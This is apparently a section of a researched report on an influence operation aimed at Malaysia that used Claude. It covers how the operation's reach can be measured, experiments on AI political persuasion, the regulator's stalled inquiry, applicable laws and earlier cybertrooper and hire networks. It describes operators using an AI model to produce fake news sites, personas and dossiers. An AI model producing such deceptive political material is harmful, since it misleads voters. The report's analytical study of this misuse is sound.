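Outsiders who find an influence operation rarely know what it was meant to achieve, so they can't easily judge whether it succeeded. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who worked at the network analysis firm Graphika, proposed a way around this in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank. His scale ranks operations by where their content travels and who passes it on. Investigators can observe both while an operation is still running. They don't have to measure changes in the targets' behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains.

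The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples of what each category could have looked like in Malaysia.

| Category | Nimmo's definition | Hypothetical Malaysian example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The fake X accounts share a story only with each other |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The story is also on YouTube, but only the operation's own accounts spread it |
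| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms | Real users share it in a Malay Facebook group and a Chinese-language Telegram channel |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A national newspaper repeats an allegation from a dossier |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A party leader posts a Malaysia Pulse article |
| Six | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Police investigate a politician because of a dossier |

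The known facts fit Category Two, but only narrowly. The operation had fake accounts on X, its own news site and a YouTube channel. However, the channel had only one video and a website is not a social network, so someone who discounted both could argue for Category One.

To justify Category Three, an investigator would need posts from real people in separate communities on more than one platform. Proving that the people were real might be the hardest part, since the operators had built a thousand accounts to pass as ordinary users. Category Four would require evidence that a newspaper or broadcaster repeated the platform's material as genuine. Coverage of Anthropic's report doesn't count, because it exposed the operation rather than spreading its claims.

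For the same reason, the regulator's inquiry does not make this a Category Six operation. The request for views on Anwar Ibrahim's account does not put it in Category Five either, because that category requires a prominent person to have spread the operation's content, and there is no evidence that the prime minister did.

Small differences between Anthropic's ratings should not carry much weight. It gave the Bangladeshi fake-news operation a Three because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, but found no evidence of an audience beyond those accounts. That could easily be a Two under Nimmo's definition. The Four it gave the Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic is easier to defend, because a radio station broadcast the material daily and local news outlets carried it.

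The Breakout Scale also suits some of the Malaysian platform's products better than others. It works for a news site meant to attract readers, but artificial views spread none of the operation's own content, and a dossier could do its damage by reaching a single official. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues more generally that the scale works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure. Anthropic itself called for additional measures in April 2025, after finding an operation whose fake personas were meant to build relationships rather than go viral.

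### Why the dashboards' totals prove little

The largest numbers in the case come from the dashboards, which showed totals of likes and views in the millions for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not verify these totals. If they were real, they were probably mostly views, because a thousand accounts would each have to like a thousand posts to produce a million likes.

Even an accurate count of the fake activity would be almost no help in measuring the operation's audience. If the thousand accounts produced three million views, for example, those views might not include a single Malaysian voter, because software can open a post without anyone reading it. The inflated counts might have led some real people to notice the posts, but a tally of fake activity would not include those people.

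Genuine likes and views are an imperfect measure of impact too. In the University of Michigan's *Measuring Impact of Disinformation Campaigns*, Nimmo discusses the problems with relying on them and says he asks where a story is spreading and who is picking it up. The dashboard figures that Anthropic describes don't show either.

### What Anthropic could not see

Anthropic's records of the Claude account would not show how many people opened Malaysia Pulse, whether real users argued with the fake accounts, or whether someone sent a dossier to a journalist.

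Anthropic found some of the material in public, and its report includes images of fake accounts that reposted the platform's content. But the report gives no readership figure for Malaysia Pulse and no count of real users who shared its stories. In its case on Russian state media, by contrast, Anthropic matched one of Claude's texts to a Telegram post with roughly 2,000 views.

The value of "no evidence of breakout" depends on how thoroughly Anthropic looked. A search of X and Malaysian news sites would probably have found a story that thousands of people were discussing, but it would have missed the same story in private WhatsApp groups. Anthropic does not describe its search in the Malaysian case or credit any outside researcher with measuring the audience, and it is unclear whether anyone else has measured it.

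Researchers could fill some of the gaps by looking for links to Malaysia Pulse from real websites, checking the view count on the archived YouTube page and examining who replied to the fake accounts. The site's hosting company may also have visitor logs. But evidence of how real users responded can disappear from public view when X removes accounts.

### What experiments show about AI persuasion

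Without audience data, experiments are the best guide to whether the material could have persuaded anyone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

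The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They raised agreement by 9.4 points in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed. Models persuaded best when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more errors. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

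Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election, then compared the two groups' preferences.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups, on a 100-point scale |
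|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 points |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots persuading people in opposite directions, so one chatbot's effect would be about half as large if both were equally persuasive. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that could use facts and evidence. When the researchers stopped them from doing so, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

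The largest effect was on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views on it, those the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those it urged to vote no. By the same logic, Malaysians' opinions of Anwar, who has been a leading politician for decades, are probably harder to change than their opinions of an unfamiliar accusation in a dossier.

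Researchers disagree about whether chatbots persuade better than ordinary campaign advertising. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot in the US experiment moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in earlier elections. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a direct comparison with 5,267 participants, in which a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. The direct comparison is better evidence on this question because it avoids comparing results from different elections, but it covered three policy issues, not candidates.

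### The 2026 follow-ups

Two later studies tested whether AI can persuade better than skilled people and whether it can get people to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The advantage seems to come from writing a lot, quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and about 55 words per message, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

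The AI's effect also faded. When the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again after five to ten months, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If Malaysia Pulse had persuaded people in mid-2026 as strongly as those conversations did, and the effect had faded at the same rate, little would remain by a general election in late 2027. Repeated exposure could sustain an effect, but the ban interrupted the supply of new articles. Fading would matter less for the state elections in July and August 2026, although Anthropic does not connect the platform with them.

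In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. But the AI versions that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. An operation might therefore get existing supporters to act without converting any opponents, and an opinion survey could miss its effect.

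### Do tailored messages work better?

The platform's constituency profiles would be most useful if messages written for a particular group worked much better than good general messages. Most recent experiments with AI suggest that the advantage is small.

In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them. Some versions also used nine demographic and political details, such as age and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Lin and colleagues found no significant loss in Poland when they removed personalisation, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of up to six points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic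 one.

The dispute over microtargeting is partly about how differently people respond to the same argument. If a good argument about fuel prices works about equally well on everyone, a campaign gains little from writing ten versions of it. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that some researchers doubt microtargeting for this reason, but says most scholars accept that it can persuade and has worked in various settings.

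A constituency profile is also much cruder than the information in these experiments. If giving a model a person's own opinion and reasons adds less than half a point, giving it the fact that 26% of people in the area are Indian will probably add even less.

However, the experiments mostly tested different ways to argue for the same position, while the operators could also choose the subject. A well-written story about a temple might get attention in one constituency and none in another. The profiles could also have helped a client decide which seats were worth spending money on, and neither use depends on finding the perfect wording for each voter.

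### Why conversations are a poor guide to fake posts

In the experiments that produced the largest effects, paid participants spent several minutes engaging with a chatbot that could answer their objections. Anthropic does not report that the Malaysian platform held conversations with voters. The platform produced articles, posts, dossiers and inflated counts, and most people can scroll past an article or post in a second.

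Experiments with fixed text are a closer match. Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word AI-written message without a conversation. Conversations were 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, which implies that the message alone moved opinions by about 7 points. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 4,829 participants, in which AI-written messages also changed opinions. Malaysia Pulse's articles could plausibly have had some effect on people who read them to the end, but participants in these experiments, like those in the DC Weekly survey, were given the text and did not have to find it themselves.

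Artificial views are even less like what these researchers tested. A view count contains no facts or arguments, so a study of persuasive writing can't show whether inflating it changes anyone's mind.

The platform hid who was behind its material, which may have given it an advantage over the experiments. Participants in both large 2025 studies knew they were talking to AI, according to Waldron. Earlier research found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so hiding the use of AI may not matter much. Hiding a political motive may matter more, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuaded people less when they thought it was biased.

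Any effect on the vote would have depended heavily on how many people the operation reached. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) gives a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for the effect of political advertising on vote choices. If a Malaysia Pulse article changed the vote of one reader in 100, a generous assumption, it would need roughly 50,000 readers in a constituency to change 500 votes there. An average constituency has about 95,000 registered voters. With 2,000 readers, the article would change about 20 votes, which could decide an extremely close seat, but few new websites have that many readers in one constituency.

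### Do operations like this matter?

Limited reach is a strong argument for the view that influence operations mostly fail. Anthropic says most of the content it found across its influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and the widest real reach came through state media with established audiences. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is per viewing. Waldron reports that David Rand, a senior author of both large 2025 studies, calls getting people to engage with a chatbot at all "a high bar to clear".

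Anthropic's cases are a biased sample, though. The operations had small audiences partly because Anthropic stopped several of them before they could grow, so their reach does not show how they would have performed if left alone. Operations that nobody detects may also be better at reaching people.

Critics of this reassuring view argue that an operation can do harm without convincing anyone, by creating a false impression of consensus. People judge what is normal or popular partly by what others appear to think. If hundreds of fake accounts repeat an accusation, a reader may conclude that many Malaysians believe it, a candidate may decide that defending the accused politician is too risky, and a journalist may report the apparent controversy.

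This argument is more plausible for some of the platform's work than for the rest. Malaysians already know their prime minister is prominent, so another million views would add little, but a few hundred reposts could make an obscure accusation against a lesser-known politician look like a national story. Real people would still have to notice the posts, though a small audience of journalists and party officials might be enough.

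Fake outlets can also reduce trust in real ones. A Malaysian who learns that Malaysia Pulse invented its reporters may become suspicious of other small news sites, including honest ones. Politicians can exploit that suspicion by dismissing accurate reports as fabrications, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Exposing a fake site could increase this harm by telling people who never saw it that such sites exist. But without exposure, readers who trusted the site would not learn that it was fake.

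Neither side has much direct evidence from real operations. Wanless (2020) observed in *On Disinformation* that effects are hard to measure even after investigators expose a campaign. The Social Science Research Council's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* presents a research review that called the evidence on how these operations affect beliefs, voting and violence "limited and scattered". Researchers could test part of the consensus argument fairly cheaply by showing Malaysian voters the same accusation with different view and repost counts, then asking how many other Malaysians they think believe it.

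## How have Malaysia's authorities and parties responded?

Malaysia's communications regulator, MCMC, began examining the case the day after Anthropic published its report. Ten weeks later, the government told Parliament that the inquiry had made no progress because Anthropic had not replied. In the meantime, politicians inside and outside the government had asked who was behind the platform, and some wanted new laws.

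### The regulator's first statement

MCMC issued its statement on the evening of 11 September. It said it took Anthropic's report seriously and was examining the issues, according to The Star's *MCMC takes Anthropic report seriously, reviewing issues raised* (2026). In the Malay text quoted by Haizan, MCMC said that the matters in the report were outside its functions and mandate and that it had no involvement in them. It said it would seek information and explanations from the parties concerned, then decide what to do within its powers, possibly with other authorities.

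MCMC's remark about its mandate most likely meant that influencing politics is not its job, not that it was refusing to investigate. The remark came just before the denial, and MCMC promised an inquiry in the same statement. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) also presented the statement as a denial that MCMC was involved in influencing political sentiment.

### Calls for an investigation

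Neow Choo Seong, information chief of MCA Youth and communications director of Barisan Nasional, made the most detailed demands, also on 11 September. According to The Straits Times, he asked why a private technology company had found the operation before Malaysia's authorities did, and how the government could be sure no similar operations were running undetected.

Neow wanted MCMC, the police and CyberSecurity Malaysia (the government's cybersecurity agency) to investigate jointly and identify the network's backers. He also called for laws against using generative AI for deepfakes, coordinated disinformation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), and asked the government to explain what safeguards it already had.

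The next day Azalina Othman Said, UMNO's information chief and a minister in the prime minister's department, called for a thorough and impartial investigation. Malaysiakini's *Azalina urges fair probe after Anthropic exposes Malaysia influence operation* (2026) reported that she wanted to know who was behind the operation, who financed it and whose interests it served. Asrol (2026), in *Siapa biayai 1,000 akaun palsu sasar Malaysia?*, also reported UMNO's call. On 16 September Abd. Halim reported another call, in which the case was described as alleged foreign interference.

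Neow and Azalina belong to parties in Barisan Nasional, Anwar's likely rival at the next election, so they had a political reason to press a case involving artificial views for his account. This motive doesn't make their questions less reasonable, and Azalina asked them as a member of his cabinet.

Civil-society groups have been quieter. In October, the Malaysian reform group Aliran published *AI-powered influence campaigns* (2026), about how vulnerable the country is to election manipulation with AI and what it should do about it. Bersih, the coalition that campaigns for clean elections, does not appear to have issued a statement on the case.

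It is also unclear whether the police or the Election Commission have opened their own inquiries. The commission runs elections but does not prosecute offences, so any criminal case would depend on investigators and the public prosecutor.

### What ministers told Parliament

The opposition raised the case in the Dewan Rakyat on 21 October, during the budget debate. Sheik Mazrul reported that Amirudin Shari of Anwar's party declined to say whether the prime minister should respond, warned about the threat from AI, and called for guidelines.

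On 4 November Fahmi Fadzil, the communications minister, said that MCMC was seeking information and clarification from Anthropic, according to The Star. His ministry repeated this on 17 November in a written reply to a member of parliament. The ministry wrote that MCMC would first obtain an explanation from Anthropic and then consider appropriate follow-up measures, according to *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), the Danish fact-checking site Tjekdet's version of a report by the news agency AFP. The passages AFP quotes give no deadline.

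Six days later, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching said that without a response, MCMC had no new information to advance its investigation. Wan Saiful Wan Jan, the opposition member who had raised the case in October, objected that her answer was identical to one given on 11 November. According to Morden, she replied, "I can only provide an answer if there are new developments." She invited members of parliament to submit any information that might help.

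No later development appears to have become public by early December.

### Anthropic's silence

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it had not replied, and the government has not published its request. Outsiders therefore don't know when MCMC wrote, what it asked for or whether it used a channel Anthropic accepts for official requests. A question about how Anthropic identified BBS Bilisim would be much easier to answer than a demand for every conversation in the account.

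Anthropic says in its report that it shared intelligence from its cases with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This does not show whether any Malaysian agency received intelligence. If one did, presumably either it was not MCMC or the intelligence did not answer MCMC's questions.

Anthropic may have legal reasons for caution, and it may hesitate to give evidence to a body that appears in the case. But publicly acknowledging the request would do it little harm. Anthropic accused a named company of manipulating another country's politics, so that country's authorities have a reasonable claim to see more of the evidence.

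MCMC had other leads. It could search its own emails and meeting records for the operators or BBS Bilisim, and ask X whether the fake accounts delivered views to the prime minister's posts. Investigators could also follow up the technical traces Anthropic published. MCMC may have done some of this without announcing it, but the November answers, as reported, mention only that it was waiting for Anthropic.

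### Can MCMC investigate this case impartially?

According to Anthropic, the operators sought a contract from MCMC. A full inquiry would therefore require MCMC to investigate its own staff and establish whether any of them met the operators, what the operators offered and whether the regulator reported the approach.

An MCMC investigation would also have to examine who ordered the views for the prime minister. Fahmi, the communications minister, belongs to Anwar's party and appoints MCMC's members. Even if the investigators did their jobs properly, voters who distrust the government would have little reason to believe a finding that cleared it.

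None of the politicians quoted in the coverage appears to have called the contract a conflict of interest. Azalina's call for impartiality and Neow's proposed joint investigation would each partly address that problem, but neither politician is known to have cited it as a reason. MCMC's only known response to the issue is its general denial of involvement.

A joint investigation would end MCMC's sole control of the evidence, but it would not be fully independent, because the police and CyberSecurity Malaysia also answer to ministers in Anwar's government. A parliamentary committee with opposition members would be more independent of the government, though it would need technical help. MCMC could also reduce the problem immediately by disclosing any contact it had with the operators and letting another body check its records.

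The government has faced a similar accusation before. In November 2025 Teo discussed a Malaysiakini report that fake accounts had boosted Anwar's popularity. Malay Mail (2025) reported that her ministry had dismissed the allegation, citing a response from Facebook's owner, Meta, that it had found no "abnormal activity". The 2026 accusation itself came from a technology company, so the ministry could not settle the matter in the same way.

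### How a regulator gets user data from a US company

The simplest way for Malaysia's authorities to get information from Anthropic is to ask for it. Anthropic can explain its findings voluntarily, but US law may limit what else it can hand over. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's communications from disclosing their contents, with exceptions such as emergencies. Companies can often choose to give a foreign government account records, such as names, payment details and IP addresses. It is unsettled how far the 1986 law covers conversations with an AI model.

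MCMC has powers under Malaysian law to demand information, but these are hard to enforce against a company whose staff and records are in the United States. To compel disclosure, Malaysia would normally use the mutual legal assistance treaty between the two countries, which has been in force since 2009. The process has four main steps:

1. Malaysian investigators identify a suspected crime and the records they need, and the attorney general sends a request to the US Department of Justice.
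2. The department checks that the request meets the terms of the treaty.
3. A US prosecutor asks a judge for an order. To obtain the contents of conversations, the prosecutor generally needs a warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime.
4. The company gives the records to the US authorities, who pass them to Malaysia.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Barack Obama estimated that such requests took about ten months on average. At that speed, a request sent in December 2026 would produce records around October 2027, by which time Malaysia may already have voted. Malaysia has no agreement like the ones that let Britain and Australia send some orders directly to American companies under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act.

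The treaty is for criminal matters, so MCMC could not use it merely to learn more about Anthropic's report. US officials may also refuse to help prosecute false or insulting political speech, because the US Constitution protects much of it. A request about fraud or stolen voter data would have a better chance than one about offensive posts. There is no public sign that Malaysia has sent a treaty request.

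Anthropic's records might not identify the client, and Malaysia would need Turkey's cooperation to obtain contracts and bank records in Istanbul. X is another American company, so Malaysia might need a separate request for the fake accounts' login records.

Malaysia can also pressure an AI company without going through a US court. In January 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexually explicit and non-consensual images. LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026) reports that Malaysia then announced legal action against X and xAI.

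The action against Grok is a weak model for the Anthropic case. The complaint about Grok was that the companies had failed to protect users from a continuing harm, whereas Anthropic had already removed the operators' account and reported them. Blocking Claude would punish Malaysians who use it for ordinary work, and it might discourage other AI companies from reporting similar operations.

### Which laws could apply?

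Malaysia has laws that could cover parts of the operation, but none fits the whole platform well. The table shows what each law would likely cover, though courts have not tested this in this case. Data-protection law might also apply to the voter records.

| Law | Relevant provision | Status | Foreign seller | Local client | AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | Section 233: false, menacing or grossly offensive communications sent with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass | In force, amended in 2025 | Possibly, but hard to enforce | Yes, if the client helped send the material | Unlikely without knowledge and intent |
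| Online Safety Act 2025 | Duty of licensed online services to reduce users' exposure to harmful content | In force since January 2026 | No, unless it runs a licensed service | No | No, unless it runs a licensed service |
| Election Offences Act 1954 | Section 4A: promoting hostility between races or classes to influence votes | In force | Hard to enforce | Yes | Unlikely |
| Planned AI bill | Unclear | Still in drafting on 17 November 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

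Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act fits the dossiers best. Prosecutors would have a fairly direct case against someone who knowingly sent false allegations about a politician online in order to harass that politician. They would need proof that someone sent a dossier, and Anthropic has not published any. A client who only paid for a dossier might argue that somebody else sent it.

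The section applies poorly to the artificial views, because a view is not obviously a false statement to anyone. The 2025 amendments added an intent to commit fraud or dishonesty, which might make it apply if the operators deceived someone for money. An accurate article under an invented reporter's name is also a doubtful case, because the section requires both a false communication and harmful intent.

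MCMC has used section 233 against fabricated political stories. In February 2026 Fahmi told Parliament that MCMC had opened eight investigations over an article that falsely linked Teresa Kok, the MP for Seputeh, to a call for halal certification of pork sales. The Star's *MCMC opens eight probe papers over fake article implicating Seputeh MP* (2026) reports that investigators had taken statements from suspects and sent four cases to the Attorney General's Chambers. The story combined race and religion in much the way the platform's operators allegedly planned to, but in this case MCMC had suspects it could question.

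The Act applies both inside and outside Malaysia, but its clause on people abroad specifically mentions licence holders and those who provide relevant services in Malaysia. A seller in Istanbul could argue that it is neither. Even if a Malaysian court rejected that argument, Malaysia would need Turkey's help to bring anyone to trial.

The Online Safety Act puts duties on services such as social networks, not on the people who post. Its list of harmful content includes child sexual abuse material, financial fraud and material that may promote hostility among the public, which could cover some posts about race or religion. The list does not include fake accounts or artificial views.

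It is also unclear whether the law's duties apply to X. They apply to licensed services, and Malaysia's licensing rules cover social media and messaging services with at least eight million users in the country. X told MCMC around the start of 2025 that it had fewer, so its obligations may depend on a user count that outsiders cannot easily check.

Section 4A of the Election Offences Act is the closest match to the 3R targeting that Anthropic describes. It covers acts before, during or after an election and carries up to five years in prison. A prosecutor would have to show a link to votes and some act or statement that tended to promote hostility, so profiling voters would not be enough on its own.

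The Act also punishes false statements about a candidate's character or conduct that are meant to affect the result. That could cover a dossier, but a politician is not normally a candidate a year before an election. A possible exception is if the unnamed opposition politician stood in the state elections in Johor or Negeri Sembilan, in July and August 2026. The dossier's date and purpose could then matter.

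In its November reply, the communications ministry said that Malaysia was drafting a bill to tighten its AI rules. As reported, the ministry did not say whether the bill would cover political manipulation, require AI companies to report misuse or give Malaysian regulators access to their records. A reporting duty could help, since Malaysian authorities apparently had no public case until Anthropic chose to publish. But it would be hard to enforce against a foreign company and useless against operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

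The best argument for Neow's proposed legislation is that none of the three existing laws clearly prohibits selling fake views to a political client. But section 233 and section 4A already give the authorities grounds to investigate parts of the platform, so the lack of a specific offence does not explain why the inquiry has stalled.

### Could new laws restrict ordinary speech?

Malaysians have recent reasons to worry about laws against false information. In April 2018, about a month before a general election, Prime Minister Najib Razak's government passed the Anti-Fake News Act. Police soon used it to investigate Mahathir Mohamad, who led the opposition campaign, for claiming that someone had sabotaged his plane. Mahathir won the election, and Parliament voted to repeal the law the following year.

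Section 233 raises a similar concern, because words such as "grossly offensive" leave officials a lot of room for judgement. In 2021 prosecutors charged Heidy Quah, a refugee rights activist, under an earlier version of the section over a Facebook post about conditions in an immigration detention centre. A court discharged her in 2022 because the charge was defective. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Malaysia had condemned TikTok memes about its king as "grossly offensive, false, menacing and insulting", which closely follows the section's wording.

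MCMC has also ordered internet providers to block several news sites seen as critical of the government. When Parliament debated the Online Safety Act and amendments to the communications law in December 2024, free-speech groups, including ARTICLE 19 and Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism, warned that the legislation would give the authorities too much power over online expression. These criticisms predate the Anthropic case, but they apply to any new law under which the same regulator would decide which political claims are false.

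Supporters of stronger laws can point to the fabricated story about Kok, since a false claim about pork and halal certification could put a politician in danger. Kok had asked the police and MCMC to act. The government has also shown some restraint. It took no action against Malaysiakini over the 2025 report on fake accounts, and Teo said the government would respect press freedom even when it disagreed with critical coverage, according to Malay Mail.

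Parliament could avoid much of the problem by regulating conduct instead of opinions. It could criminalise selling fake engagement to political clients or running a large network of invented people for payment. A court could decide such a case from invoices and account records, without ruling on whether a post about Islam or the royal family was true or offensive.

Even this kind of law would need limits, because a whistleblower with one anonymous account also hides an identity, and an activist may run several accounts for safety. A law that applied only to paid operations using a large number of false identities would cover what Anthropic describes and leave most anonymous critics alone. It would miss unpaid volunteers who run fake accounts for a party, but that may be acceptable in a country where officials have often used broad speech laws against their critics.

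## How does it compare with earlier influence operations, in Malaysia and for hire?

Most parts of the Malaysian platform have precedents. Malaysian parties paid people to argue for them online long before language models could write a convincing post, and firms elsewhere already sold fake accounts and fake news sites to political clients. Koh described the 2026 case as part of a continuing effort to manipulate what Malaysians see online, "now augmented with AI".

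### Paid cybertroopers

In Malaysia, "cybertroopers" are people who push a party's line online, often for money and under false names. Leong and Loh, who study Malaysian digital politics, trace them to a media unit that the government set up when the opposition began to do well on the internet. The unit recruited political bloggers, who later moved to social media and ran fake accounts. They mostly attacked the opposition or made the government look popular. The platform's dossiers and its million views for the prime minister would have served the same two purposes.

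Outsiders rarely see the instructions behind influence operations. Niki Cheong's doctoral thesis, *Cybertrooping and the online manipulation of political communication in Malaysia*, is an exception. It analyses 125 emails containing instructions for cybertroopers before the 2013 general election. Researchers otherwise depend mostly on leaks, lawsuits, journalism and statistical analysis of posts.

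Automated accounts also appeared early. Sunway University's *Digital Media and Disinformation in Malaysia* describes a set of them, most with Russian-sounding names in Cyrillic script, and says Twitter (now X) removed about 500. The names do not show that Russia was involved, because someone in Malaysia could have bought the accounts from a vendor that made them for another market.

Until 2018, the parties in government paid for most cybertroopers, according to *Increased Cybertrooper Activity in Malaysia's State Elections*, a Fulcrum article by Benjamin Loh and Sarah Ali. When Barisan Nasional lost power that year, many cybertroopers probably lost their jobs and began working for whichever major party would pay. In the August 2023 state elections, Loh and Ali found signs of cybertroopers on both sides. Those supporting Anwar's coalition were strongest on Twitter, and those supporting Perikatan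 Nasional were strongest on Facebook. One tweet from a suspected pro-government cybertrooper, which suggested that the opposition would ruin Selangor's water supply, had 3 million views but fewer than 3,000 likes.

Loh and Ali identified cybertroopers partly by their anonymity and partisanship, which volunteers can share. They acknowledge that paid accounts are hard to tell from those of committed party supporters. Still, a market for political posting evidently existed in Malaysia well before Malaysia Pulse's domain was registered.

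The influence-for-hire market still employs people. In May 2026, Batam News Asia's *Paid To Provoke* relayed a Malaysian newspaper's account of teams with central coordinators, state chiefs and ordinary operators. A source in the trade said an ordinary operator earned about RM2,000 a month, and the article put the highest pay at RM10,000. At wholesale prices, RM2,000 would buy several million artificial views, but these can't fully replace an operator who can follow an argument and reply in local slang.

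### The network Meta linked to the police

The closest Malaysian precedent in size dates from 2022. *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues, 2022) described a network of 596 Facebook accounts, 180 pages, 11 groups and 72 Instagram accounts that Meta had removed from its services. Nimmo, who proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020, was then Meta's head of threat intelligence.

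The network supported the coalition then in power, accused its critics of corruption and promoted the police. Some of its pages posed as independent news organisations, as Malaysia Pulse later did. Its operators posted mainly on weekdays and took breaks for lunch, which suggests office work. Researchers at Clemson University had found a small part of the network and at first suspected it came from China, but Meta's investigation "found links to the Royal Malaysia Police".

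The police denied Meta's allegation and said they were gathering more information about it, according to SoyaCincau's *PDRM denies Meta's accusation* (2022). Meta had not explained what the links were, so outsiders had to take them largely on trust, as they did with the link to BBS Bilisim four years later.

The 2022 network had fewer accounts than the Malaysian platform and no known help from a language model, but its audience is much better documented. Meta reported that about 427,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's pages, though some may have been fake or inactive. There are no such audience figures for the platform. The network's operators had spent around $6,000 on advertising.

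### The accounts on Anwar's Facebook page

In September 2025, Malaysiakini's *Investigation* identified at least 263 accounts that the site said were working together to boost Anwar on his Facebook page. They wrote nearly a quarter of the comments that Malaysiakini sampled over three months, according to the full text, which the blog Malaysians Must Know the Truth reposted. The government dismissed the allegation of fake support.

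The reporters found that the accounts reused the same phrases, such as praise for the RM1,700 minimum wage. The accounts were busiest on weekday afternoons and evenings, whereas ordinary users commented most in the evenings and at weekends. They also found 27 clusters of accounts that often posted within the same ten minutes. One account, which had posted six comments in under two minutes, belonged to a state-level official in the youth wing of Anwar's party. He said he was a party supporter acting on his own, not a cybertrooper.

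The prime minister's office denied knowing about the network and said that neither the government nor the party had ordered or funded it. Meta told Malaysiakini that it had found no evidence of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for organised deception with fake accounts (*No sign of policy violations on Anwar's FB page, says Meta*, 2025). Malaysiakini stood by its report, according to Malay Mail.

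Meta and Malaysiakini may have been answering different questions. Meta treats a network as coordinated inauthentic behaviour only if fake accounts are central to it, according to the definition that Nimmo and colleagues gave in 2022. Party workers who paste the same script from their own accounts might mislead readers about a politician's popularity without meeting that definition. This does not fully settle the dispute, because Malaysiakini had also sent Meta examples of accounts that misrepresented who was behind them. At least 76 of the 263 accounts disappeared after the reporters began asking questions, but it is unclear whether Meta or the accounts' owners removed them.

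The earlier allegations make it more believable that someone would want to inflate Anwar's numbers, but they are not evidence of who made the request in 2026. Nobody has publicly connected the Facebook accounts with the platform, and parties on both sides of Malaysian politics have apparently used cybertroopers.

### Influence for hire before generative AI

Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, is probably the best-documented older example of fake-account software for hire. In 2022, three undercover reporters posed as consultants for a client who wanted to delay an election in an African country. They secretly filmed the group's leader, Tal Hanan, demonstrating the software, Advanced Impact Media Solutions (AIMS). A consortium led by the journalism network Forbidden Stories published the results in February 2023, a month before Anthropic first released Claude to the public.

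AIMS controlled more than 30,000 fake profiles, about 30 times as many as the Malaysian platform. Some profiles had accounts on several services, so anyone looking up the person would find a consistent history. Hanan also showed the reporters a tool for creating websites that the profiles could promote. In his sales pitch, he said he charged between €6 million and €15 million to interfere in an election, and claimed to have worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns, 27 of them successfully. Hanan denied wrongdoing.

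The reporters could check part of the pitch, though, by asking for a demonstration. The group's accounts spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu with a large social media following, had died. The posts exposed some of the fake profiles, which the reporters then traced to other campaigns in about 20 countries. No outsider is known to have tested the Malaysian platform this way.

Cheaper firms also ran influence operations. The 2022 report by Nimmo and colleagues that described the Malaysian network also described a network they linked to Mind Force, an Israeli public relations firm. Its operators used 259 Facebook accounts and 107 Instagram accounts, and invented charities and news organisations to influence people in Angola, Nigeria and Gaza. They appear to have bought likes partly to show their backers that the campaigns were working, and the Malaysian dashboards may have served the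 same purpose.

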